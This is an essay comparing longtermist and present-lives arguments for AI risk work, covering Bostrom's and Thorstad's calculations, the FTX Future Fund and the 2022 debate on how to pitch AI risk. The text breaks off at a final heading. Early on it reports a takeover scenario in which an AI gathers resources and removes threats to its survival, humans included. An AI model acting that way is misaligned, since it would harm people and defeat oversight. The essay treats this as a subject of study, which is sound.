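# Longtermist and present-lives arguments for working on AI risk

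## The two arguments for working on AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. People who work to prevent this have defended their work with two arguments. The first is that an enormous number of people could live in the centuries to come, and they never will if humanity dies out. The second is the danger to the eight billion or so people alive now. Philosophers developed the first argument in the early 2000s, and it spread through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to help others. EA also supplied much of the early money and staff for AI risk work. In the 2020s, many advocates have begun to lead with the second argument instead.

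Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe two routes to catastrophe in *The case for strong longtermism*. In a takeover, an AI system of roughly human ability improves its design until it far exceeds human ability. It then gathers resources and removes threats to its survival, which could include humans, because doing so makes almost any goal easier to reach. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian government gets such a system first, uses it to dominate the world, and hands power to a machine that enforces the government's ideology for as long as civilisation lasts.

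Both arguments are separate from concern about the harm AI already does, for example when biased software turns down a loan or an unreliable program gives bad medical advice. Those harms also fall on people alive today, so they are easily confused with the subject of the second argument, which is a near-term catastrophe, meaning one that could come within the lifetimes of people now living. Someone can worry a great deal about such a catastrophe and very little about present harms, or the reverse.

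### Premises, conclusions and terms

The argument from future generations goes roughly like this:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, the expected number of people who will live in the future is vast.
2. It matters greatly whether those people get to live, and it matters no less because they would live later.
3. AI could cause extinction or some equally permanent loss, and work done now can make that slightly less likely.
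4. So even a slight reduction in the risk is worth more than almost anything else the same effort could achieve.

And the argument from present lives:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill most or all of the people alive today.
2. There is a substantial chance of this within their lifetimes.
3. Work done now can lower that chance by enough to justify its cost.
4. So the work is worth doing for the sake of people alive today, whatever one thinks about future generations.

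A person can hold both arguments. Both rest on the factual claims that AI could be catastrophic and that people can do something about it. They differ in whose lives are counted and in how likely the catastrophe has to be to justify the work.

Longtermism is the view that looking after the interests of future generations is a key moral priority today. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) give much the same definition in *Essays on Longtermism*. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, complains that this wording makes a radical view sound like a platitude, because longtermists have far longer timescales in mind than most people who care about the future. Strong longtermism holds that the interests of future generations should be *the* key priority, above all others. Greaves and MacAskill defend a more exact version. They claim that in the most important decisions people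 face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now, and does much more good there than in the near future. They make a parallel claim about what people ought to do, as distinct from what would be best.

An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of disaster on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference with two imaginary wars, one that kills 99 per cent of the world's people and one that kills everybody. He thought the second was many times worse because it also prevents all future lives. The gap is much smaller if we count only the eight billion people now alive, since the first war kills 7.92 billion of them and the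 second kills 80 million more.

Counting that way is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, here those who already exist. In a note to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gives the usual reason why future people drop out of the count. Almost anything that changes the far future also changes which sperm meets which egg, so the alternatives contain different people, and hardly anyone in either is better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. How much weight to give this is still disputed. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, notes that philosophers disagree about whether adding happy people to the world is good at all, and that Greaves and MacAskill offer a way to avoid this problem by improving the lives of whatever large population will exist anyway. That approach fits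 the risk of entrenchment by AI better than the risk of extinction.

### Bostrom's sums

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies holds about 10¹³ stars and that each star could support 10¹⁰ people. On those figures, each second's delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying technology along. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades wastes a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. That is the right order of magnitude, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

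Bostrom derived this conclusion for utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being. He thought it would also hold for anyone who adds up the good of separate people without heavily discounting those who live later. His argument gives readers who reject that way of adding no reason to accept the conclusion.

In a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom left out the stars and made the point with numbers he called conservative. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a critic of the argument, reconstructs the calculation. Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose somebody lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected number of lives saved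 is the number at stake multiplied by the change in probability:

- counting future lives, 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million;
- counting only the 8 billion people now alive, 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 80.

Saving 80 lives is still worthwhile, but whether working on AI risk is a good way to do it depends on the cost, which would hardly matter if the work saved 100 million.

### Small probabilities and distant dates

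So many people could live in the future that even a very small probability of extinction means a large expected loss. The date of extinction also makes little difference. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, extinction in 2150 would destroy only one ten-millionth less of the future than extinction in 2050. An advocate of the argument from future generations can therefore concede that the date is unknown, and that extinction may well never happen, without weakening the argument much.

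The argument from present lives depends on when a catastrophe would happen. By 2150 nearly everyone now alive will have died of other causes, so preventing a catastrophe that year would save almost none of them. The argument also depends on how likely the catastrophe is, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. If AI had a one in a million chance of killing everyone now alive within their lifetimes, eliminating the risk would save 8,000 expected lives. If the chance were one in ten, eliminating it would save 800 million expected lives, and removing a hundredth of it would save 8 million.

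Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on AI risk with the distribution of bednets against malaria, their benchmark for doing good in the near future. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, a deliberately low figure given that the expert estimates they cite run from 1 to 10 per cent. They also suppose that a billion dollars, carefully spent, would prevent one in a hundred of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Every $100 then lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. With 10²⁴ expected future beings, their main estimate, that is worth a trillion lives, and with 10¹⁴, the most restricted figure they use, it is worth 100. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, so on these assumptions spending on AI risk does at least 4,000 times as much good.

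If we count the eight billion people alive today instead of future people, the same $100 saves at most 0.008 lives, about a third of what it would save if spent on bednets. This is an upper limit because many of those people would die of other causes before the century ends. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent and everything else stays the same, the figure rises to 0.8 lives, and AI work is again well ahead of bednets. These inputs are all uncertain, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Even so, the calculation shows that a hundredfold change in the probability of catastrophe can decide the question for someone counting present lives but makes no practical difference for someone counting future lives.

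The longtermist argument also has a weakness. It multiplies a tiny probability by a huge payoff, which many people consider a bad way to decide anything, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that they may be unable to do without their assumption about how to treat very small probabilities. The argument from present lives avoids this problem as long as the probability it relies on is high.

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that extinction would cut perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion lives then in progress, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view should treat existential risk as a "very important but not completely dominating concern". But he added that such a person might also have reason to want advanced technology soon, because it might save people now alive from dying of old age.

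### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of risk tend to hurt the argument from future generations, though one might expect them to help both arguments. He develops this more fully in a later paper, *High risk, low reward*. He grants the total utilitarian view and the expected-value reasoning, but disputes the assumed size of the future.

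Let every century of human existence have the same value, *v*, and let every century carry the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, through the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20 per cent, the terms are 0.8*v*, 0.64*v*, 0.512*v* and so on, which add up to 4*v*. The whole future of humanity is then worth as much as four centuries. That risk is close to the one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 that the philosopher Toby Ord gives. If *r* is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth as much as 999 centuries.

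Suppose this century's risk is cut by a fraction *f*, say a tenth, while every later century stays as dangerous as before. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything that may follow. The cut raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Higher risk means that the same fractional cut removes more danger, but also that survival is worth less, and in this model the two effects balance exactly. Even eliminating all of this century's risk adds only the value of one extra century. If *f* is instead a fixed number of percentage points, the cut is worth *f* × *v*/*r*, which falls as risk rises.

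Bostrom's example yields far fewer expected lives under these assumptions. A century in his conservative scenario contains a billion lives. Taking 10⁻⁸ off this century's risk when *r* is 20 per cent gains 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2, or 50 expected lives, compared with his 100 million. With ten billion people per century, the gain would be 500. The difference is so large because, as Thorstad explains, Bostrom's figure concerns cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at any point in a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Reducing cumulative risk by 10⁻⁸ therefore requires an enormous reduction in risk in each of ten million centuries, most of them too distant for anyone acting now to affect.

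A richer future raises the value of reducing risk only to a limited extent. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, Thorstad finds that cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries, while cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 495. The future also might not be populous. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates stay below replacement and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born, even with no catastrophe. If thirty billion people are yet to be born, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would save an expected 300 lives.

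### Whether the danger will pass

The standard reply is that the risk *r* is not constant. Humanity may be living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which people have acquired the means to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control them. On this view, if humanity survives the period, the risk falls to a low level and stays there. The future is then long, which makes surviving the period very valuable.

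Thorstad accepts that this would work and asks what it takes. Let the perils last *N* centuries at risk *r*, and let *S* be the value of the safe world afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *S*.

The left-hand term never exceeds *v*, so a large value can only come from the right-hand one. If *r* is 20 per cent, the perils last two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent, it is worth 160. If the perils last 20 centuries, those figures fall to 0.4 and 3. At 50 centuries both are 0.1, the same as without the reply. The reply therefore supports a large value only if the perils are brief and the risk afterwards is close to zero.

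Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a large fall in risk and finds none persuasive. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but say little about how wisdom would reduce risk a thousandfold. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, rich societies spend more and more on safety, as they do on clean air. Thorstad rates this among the best arguments available, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology. He also objects that it assumes societies divide their resources in the best possible way. The third suggestion, settling other planets, would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand for the next century. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine able to control the Earth.

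A fourth suggestion, which Thorstad leaves aside for lack of space, is that advanced AI might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This seems to be a real gap in the objection as it applies to AI, because many people who fear AI most also expect it to settle humanity's fate, for better or worse. If the perils last for only one century, the right-hand term of his formula becomes *f* × *r* × *S*, which rises with the risk. If they last for two, it rises until *r* reaches 50 per cent. His surprising result, that pessimism undermines the case for prevention, therefore holds only if the danger lasts for long.

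Defenders of the argument have a second reply: nobody should be sure either way. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. The post also suggests that even a constant risk may be much lower than critics suppose. This uncertainty strengthens the argument considerably. A person who gives only one chance in ten to the version with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 per cent still values the cut at 16 centuries. That is far less than Bostrom's hundred million lives for a hundred-millionth of risk, but far more than the simple model's maximum gain of one century. The objection does show that the argument from future generations depends on a forecast of the risks in later centuries,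 which cannot be derived from the number of lives the Earth or the galaxy could hold.

### What high risk does to each argument

The argument from present lives does not depend on such a forecast. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive within their lifetimes, then cutting its probability *r* by a fraction *f* saves an expected *f* × *r* × 8 billion lives. The table applies both arguments to two kinds of risk reduction, using Thorstad's constant-risk model for the future.

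| Risk this century | Expected future | A tenth off the risk: future gained | A tenth off the risk: living people saved | 0.1 percentage point off: future gained | 0.1 percentage point off: living people saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 0.1 century | 160 million | 0.005 century | 8 million |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 0.1 century | 8 million | 0.1 century | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 0.1 century | 800,000 | 1 century | 8 million |

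If the work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion, a higher starting risk does not strengthen the argument from future generations, but it strengthens the argument from present lives proportionally. If the work reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a higher starting risk leaves the number of living people saved unchanged and shrinks the value of the future gained. In both cases, the higher the risk, the more the case depends on people who already exist. A proportional reduction is probably the more realistic assumption for a new field, where finding a way to make AI systems safer removes some share of the danger, however large the danger is.

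Thorstad himself accepts that some efforts against existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and says his models give little reason to doubt those efforts. The 160 million in the table is an upper bound, though, because it treats a risk spread over a hundred years as if all of it fell on people now living. Someone who expects the danger to arrive mainly after 2080 would have to use a much lower figure.

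## Longtermism as a public name, 2017 to 2022

For years the people who accepted the argument from future generations had no name for their view. They usually said they were interested in existential risk reduction. In 2017 Toby Ord, who was writing a book on existential risk, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith started asking colleagues for a better term. That October William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had helped found effective altruism, proposed "longtermism".

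MacAskill thought the older phrase, "existential risk reduction", was clumsy and negative. He also objected that it conflated reducing existential risk with caring about the distant future. Someone who cares little about the distant future might still want to reduce existential risk, because they think extinction is likely this century and preventing it is a good way to help people already alive. Someone else might care about the distant future but work on the world's values or political institutions instead. Unlike "existential risk reduction", "longtermism" refers to a reason for doing work rather than a kind of work. When EA organisations later introduced work on AI under the newer word, they were presenting it through only one of the two arguments for doing it.

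His original definition said that the value of our actions depends above all on how they affect the very long-run future, which is roughly strong longtermism. In 2019 he suggested using "longtermism" on its own for a milder claim. Reich and Manuali quote his reasons in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review of his later book. He guessed that most people, including policymakers and business leaders, would find the milder claim attractive, whereas even supporters found the strong one unintuitive. He also thought that longtermists would get most of what they wanted if the public accepted the milder claim. He pointed out that environmentalists say the environment matters without claiming that it always matters most.

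Philosophers continued to defend the strong version, including Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Readers who went from the public version to the academic papers found a much more demanding view, and critics emphasized the difference.

### *The Precipice* and Torres's charge

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. Because the estimates covered only the next century, a reader worried only about people now alive also had reason to take the AI figure seriously. But Ord described the stakes mainly in terms of the future, as the loss of humanity's "vast and glorious" potential.

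In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Émile P. Torres (2022), a former visiting scholar at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls this reasoning dangerous and accuses longtermists of giving the rich a moral excuse to neglect people who are suffering now. Torres's argument starts with a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity settled the local supercluster. That percentage comes to ten billion people, so someone who compares only the number of people helped would leave the billion in poverty.

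Another of Torres's examples has two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will come to exist by a millionth of a percentage point. The expected number of lives is a million either way, so a longtermist would have to be indifferent between the buttons, while someone with a person-affecting view would press the first. This is the better example because it isolates the premise in dispute.

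Torres then collects remarks that seem to show longtermists actually drawing such conclusions. Bostrom called the world wars and the Black Death "mere ripples" in the history of humankind, and warned against frittering away resources on "feel-good projects". Nick Beckstead wrote in his 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to existential risk research, said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. Torres infers from these remarks that longtermists need not worry much about a climate disaster that kills or displaces millions, so long as civilisation recovers.

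Longtermists replied that Torres had cut the quotations short. Bostrom's sentence calling existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" begins by limiting the claim to standard utilitarians, and he is not one. Just after describing the collapse of civilisation as a small misstep for mankind, he adds that we should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Beckstead's remark was about knock-on effects, such as the chance that the person saved will invent something useful. His comparison held other things equal, which they are not, because money saves far more lives in poor countries. He was giving thousands of dollars to charities for the global poor while earning about $20,000 a year as a graduate student. Longtermists also said that they cared about climate change and had helped raise millions to address it, but that an extra dollar or researcher would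 probably do more good against dangers that few others were working on.

The reply is convincing about the quotations and the motives of the people quoted, but it does less to answer the complaint about priorities. The defenders grant that longtermists put fewer resources into climate change than into AI or pandemics. They explain that anyone with limited money has to pass over someone, and that even a climate campaigner could have fed the hungry instead. That is true, but Torres objects to a particular ranking, in which people who may never exist can outweigh people who are ill or hungry today. Strong longtermism still includes that ranking when the quotations are read in context.

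Torres also quotes Tallinn as expecting superintelligence to be an existential risk "in the next 10 or 50 years", and treats Tallinn's hopes for a friendly machine as a sort of religion. A more direct answer to Torres in the case of AI was that, if Tallinn is right about the dates, most of the people Torres accuses longtermists of neglecting are in danger.

### The funds

By 2022 the word "longtermism" had spread from philosophy papers to the names of funds. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained that it took up a growing share of EA's "branding", giving as examples the EA grantmaker Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund and a forthcoming book by MacAskill. MacAskill replied that he preferred to promote what he fundamentally believed. Alexander noted that the average biosecurity project supported by either fund aimed to prevent a pandemic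 in the next 10 to 30 years. Such work would protect people alive today.

The FTX Future Fund used far more ambitious language. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had followed the EA advice to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job and giving the money away. Beckstead ran the fund, and MacAskill was on the team. At its launch in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it would support ambitious projects "to improve humanity's long-term prospects". It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute up to $1 billion. Its list of interests began with the safe development of AI, followed by biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself, though the staff said the order did not reflect their priorities.

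By the summer, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received the most, 76, but only $20 million, 15 per cent of the money. Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million in 30 grants, and effective altruism received $34 million in 61. The AI grants included $1.5 million for research at Cornell on alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students.

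The fund's own staff chose 25 grants, which made up more than half of the money. The rest went through an open call for applications and through over a hundred outsiders, who each had a budget from the fund to spend as they chose. Staff chose only one of the 76 AI grants. The outsiders made 60, and the other 15 came through the open call. Overall, the most famous longtermist fund spent more on the movement that supplied its ideas than on AI.

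The open call also gave some indication of who the longtermist message reached. The fund had hoped to attract sympathetic founders from outside, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*. It received over 1,700 applications and funded 69, but most of the applications it found interesting came from people already in EA or working on the same problems, which disappointed the staff. This is weak evidence about the message, because applicants had only three weeks to apply and many founders may have had other plans.

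Accounts differ on how much the fund committed before it closed. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, gives $160 million by 1 September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds $50 million from the outsiders with budgets, but the fund's earlier total already included their grants, so ChainCatcher may have counted them twice. An EA Forum entry puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million. Some of the difference could be money promised but never paid, but the entry does not explain its figure.

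### *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill's book appeared in August 2022. He argues that future people count, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people today can make their lives better. He illustrates the scale with pages of small figures, each standing for ten billion people, and estimates that the human future could fill 20,000 such pages. Most of the argument is about whether anyone can influence events so far ahead. His main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he attributes to a particular political campaign rather than to economic forces that would have ended it anyway.

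In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill defends the milder form of longtermism and leaves the strong form to an appendix. The dangers he discusses include extinction, the collapse of civilisation, economic stagnation and what he calls value lock-in, in which powerful AI makes one set of values permanent. In a footnote, he puts the chance that humans lose control to AI this century at around 3 per cent. Piper writes in her review of the book, which has the same title, that this is much lower than most longtermists would put it. Even a 3 per cent chance would mean 240 million expected deaths if such a takeover killed everyone now alive. But the book presented AI takeover as a fairly minor worry to the readers it introduced to longtermism.

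MacAskill did use the argument from present lives when he introduced the book to the public. *The Case for Longtermism* (MacAskill 2022) describes a "remarkable overlap" between what is best for people living now and for their descendants. He gives clean energy as an example, because air pollution kills millions of people every year, and says the same holds for preventing pandemics, controlling AI and lowering the risk of nuclear war. He uses the overlap to reassure readers that caring about posterity will require little sacrifice from the living, not as a substitute for the longtermist case.

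MacAskill's book received enormous publicity and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Alexander, in *Book Review*, joked that if the point of publishing a book is to have a public relations campaign, MacAskill is the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. Elon Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" in a tweet, and *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* quotes it as evidence of the power and money behind the idea.

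### What the reviewers said

Much of the praise was for the scale of the subject and MacAskill's skill in presenting it. City Journal, surveying the reviews, quotes the *Guardian* calling the book "a thrilling perspective for humanity". In a review also titled *What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist describes the book's analogies and metaphors as often captivating. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* welcomed the book from a pro-growth perspective and dwelt on MacAskill's fear that a shrinking population would halt technological progress.

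Several hostile reviewers made Torres's complaint in milder terms. Baggini argued in *Save the Children's Children* that, by implication, wars, the pandemic and the cost of living would become mere details of history. PopMatters' *Could Longtermism Cause Short-Term Damage?* criticized the book for overlooking present needs. In the *Boston Review*, Setiya objected to the idea that humanity's long-term survival matters more than preventing suffering and death in the near future, and called the arguments for it shaky.

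Other critics were at least as interested in who liked the book. A *Washington Post* reviewer called its outlook "tailor-made" for the elites of technology, finance and philosophy. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* described the book as a blend of techno-optimism and utopianism, with AI driving endless growth. That criticism addresses some longtermists' hopes for AI and has little to do with whether AI might kill people.

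Reich and Manuali made the sharpest criticism of the label, arguing that MacAskill faced a dilemma. Strong longtermism was radical and few readers would accept it, while the milder view only told people to care about their descendants, which they already did without a new theory. They concluded that he had hidden the strong view for the sake of the brand, which they called less than respectable. This accusation seems too harsh, since they also report that the appendix distinguishes the two views and that MacAskill had discussed his choice of words in public. But they were right that he had chosen the definition partly for its appeal.

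They also believed that the practical conclusions would hold without longtermism. They argued that advances in AI and bioengineering, together with climate change, threaten humanity soon enough that concern for the current generation and the near future is sufficient reason to act. This is the argument from present lives, made here by two critics who wanted the work to continue without the longtermist philosophy. They gave no figure for the risk, however, so their argument is incomplete.

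Piper, who shared most of MacAskill's outlook, made a similar point from inside EA. She thought his plans for improving the values of the distant future were too vague to act on. She pointed out that abolition is justified mostly by what it did for people who were already enslaved, and for their children and grandchildren. Most longtermists she knew cared about the trillions who might come later, but they were trying to stop a specific technology from killing everyone within the next hundred years. "Most longtermists are scared", she wrote, and she found no such fear in the book.

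AI was central for Piper but not for most of the other reviewers. The *New Yorker* profile *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022) asked in its standfirst whether a movement that had set out to help the global poor and now worried about "runaway A.I." had lost its way. In a comment under Alexander's post that August, MacAskill wrote that most of the media coverage had been positive, and that the criticism he had met was mainly about Musk's endorsement, the movement's ties to billionaires and the usual objections to utilitarianism. He added that many people on Twitter hated the idea of AI risk and thought of it as an obsession of technology workers or a doomsday cult. MacAskill was not an impartial judge of his own reception, and he was writing in only the first few weeks. But if he was right, public dislike of the cause did not depend on the word "longtermism".

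### The collapse of FTX

In October 2022 MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) described the FTX Future Fund and a separate Longtermism Fund as spending millions on "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". Most of that money was gone by mid-November, when FTX ran out of funds and declared bankruptcy. According to Fortune (2022), the whole Future Fund team resigned on 10 November, writing that it would be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

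The status of every Future Fund grant was unclear, and Kahn described recipients scrambling to find out what would happen to theirs. HelixNano, a company developing a universal Covid vaccine, had been awarded $10 million; the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that promotes the movement, $13.9 million; and the grantmaker Longview, $15 million. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had already turned down $7.5 million after looking into the source. For AI work, losing future grants was probably worse than losing existing ones. The fund had put about $20 million into AI in its first few months, and Bankman-Fried had pledged to give away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion.

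The movement's reputation suffered just as quickly. MacAskill said he could not tell which was stronger, his rage at Bankman-Fried or his self-hatred for falling for the deception. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to EA, tweeted that EA had either encouraged the unethical behaviour or provided a convenient rationalisation for it, and that "either is bad". In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) dates the change in the public mood to those weeks and describes a story common in the press afterwards, in which longtermists had enriched their own institutions by indulging their donors' techno-utopian fantasies.

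That story mixes three complaints, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the damage. Two predate the collapse. Torres had attacked the philosophy before the FTX Future Fund existed, and reviewers had attacked its billionaire admirers in the summer and autumn of 2022. The third, about the fraud, was new in November, but people immediately took the fraud as evidence for the other two. Critics of utilitarian thinking had long warned that it excuses harmful means for the sake of good ends, and Bankman-Fried now looked like an example. MacAskill answered that anyone thinking clearly in EA should reject such reasoning, and cited passages in which he and Ord had done so. Kahn observed that the passages were partly utilitarian, because in them the two men warned that the bad publicity from doing harm would do more damage to the cause.

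The backers are also hard to separate from the philosophy, since Bankman-Fried said he went into finance because of it. MacAskill had advised him to earn to give in 2012, five years before the word "longtermism" existed, so the scandal was about effective altruism at least as much as about the distant future. But the fund had "future" in its name and MacAskill on its team, and MacAskill had spent that summer promoting a book about the future in major newspapers. *What We Owe the Past*, a review written after the collapse, calls the affair a bad look for someone who had staked his career on a commitment to all of humanity.

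In the *New Yorker* article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, Lewis-Kraus noted that earlier financial scandals, such as Bernie Madoff's, had no school of philosophy attached to them. A New York court convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and money laundering on 2 November 2023. New Statesman (2023) then asked how much MacAskill had known and whether his big idea was fundamentally flawed. These are separate questions, but an organisation deciding whether to keep calling itself longtermist had to expect both.

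## The 2022 debate over how to introduce AI risk

In the months before MacAskill's book came out, several people who shared his worry about AI argued that newcomers should hear first about the danger to their own lives. Most of the debate took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, between February and August 2022. Nearly all participants already wanted more work on AI risk but disagreed about how to explain it to newcomers.

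### Nanda's two numbers

In February, Neel Nanda argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* that two factual claims justify most of what EA asks people to do. The claims were that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He thought these claims mattered on most reasonable moral views, so introductions to EA could leave out the moral philosophy.

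Nanda worked full time on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, had some sympathy with person-affecting views and did not really consider himself a longtermist. Yet he thought these views made almost no difference to what he should do. He mainly criticised EA groups' introductory courses, which often taught strong longtermism and Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste.

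He reasoned that most intelligent people already find the claims about AI and pandemics weird, and that each further claim may make a listener give up. In the discussion under his post, he described this as a limited budget for weird ideas, best spent on the facts. Somebody who accepts the probabilities will probably support the work whatever they think about future people, whereas a longtermist who rejects the probabilities will disagree with most of what EA does.

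Nanda's short case for the 1 per cent starts from the human brain. Evolution had to produce a brain that could run on limited energy and fit through the birth canal, so engineers may well be able to do better. Gorillas survive largely because humans want them to, and humans could end up in the same position. Like Greaves and MacAskill, he thought a capable machine might seek power, and he added that specifying the right goal for one is notoriously hard. His own estimate was 10 to 20 per cent, but he argued only for 1 per cent because he thought that was enough. For pandemics, he asked readers to imagine Covid with the 30 per cent death rate of smallpox.

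He also wanted probabilities high enough that nobody would need a theory of expected value to take them seriously. People expect bridges and planes to have far less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, even if they have never heard of expected utility.

Commenters raised several difficulties. Even if the risk is 1 per cent, it may not be possible to reduce it, and some people in the field think that careless work on AI or biology makes matters worse. Nanda guessed that the movement's combined efforts could cut the risk from AI by about a tenth. Someone who already works on factory farming can also answer that their own problem is important and neglected. Nanda accepted that people could reasonably put factory farming, climate change or global poverty first. This weakens his claim that the moral philosophy is an unnecessary distraction, because a newcomer choosing between these causes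 has to compare them, and the comparison depends partly on how much future people count.

Another commenter doubted that the factual case for AI risk was easier to explain than longtermism. Nanda's minimal case for AI risk fills more than a page, while it takes only a couple of sentences to argue that future people matter as much as present ones and that there could be a great many of them. The commenter also thought that people who accept longtermism become more willing to examine strange claims about extinction, so accepting it might increase their tolerance for weird ideas.

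### Alexander's version

Alexander published *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* on 6 April. He had read Nanda's post but had not realised how closely his own resembled it, and he apologised in the comments for "accidentally plagiarizing" Nanda. Other readers pointed out that the researcher Carl Shulman had made much the same argument on a podcast.

Alexander's version was more personal. He wrote that if you are under about fifty, unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) "might kill you and everyone you know". He called this wording deliberately inflammatory and contrasted it with the usual approach of asking people whether they care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

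Alexander took his dates from *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052, where "transformative" means changing the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By August 2022 she had revised her median date to 2040. Her forecasts covered when such AI would arrive, but not how likely it was to kill people. Alexander gave no figure for that either, so a reader who accepted Cotra's dates still could not tell how much danger they were in.

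He had three reasons for preferring to talk about existential risk. It gives listeners a compelling problem without asking them to accept controversial philosophy. It heads off the accusation, which Torres had been making, that the speaker is neglecting people who suffer now. And it directs objections to the question that most needs an answer, whether there is really a high chance that everyone will die soon. He thought philosophers motivated by longtermism should still say so.

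### Poverty or nuclear war

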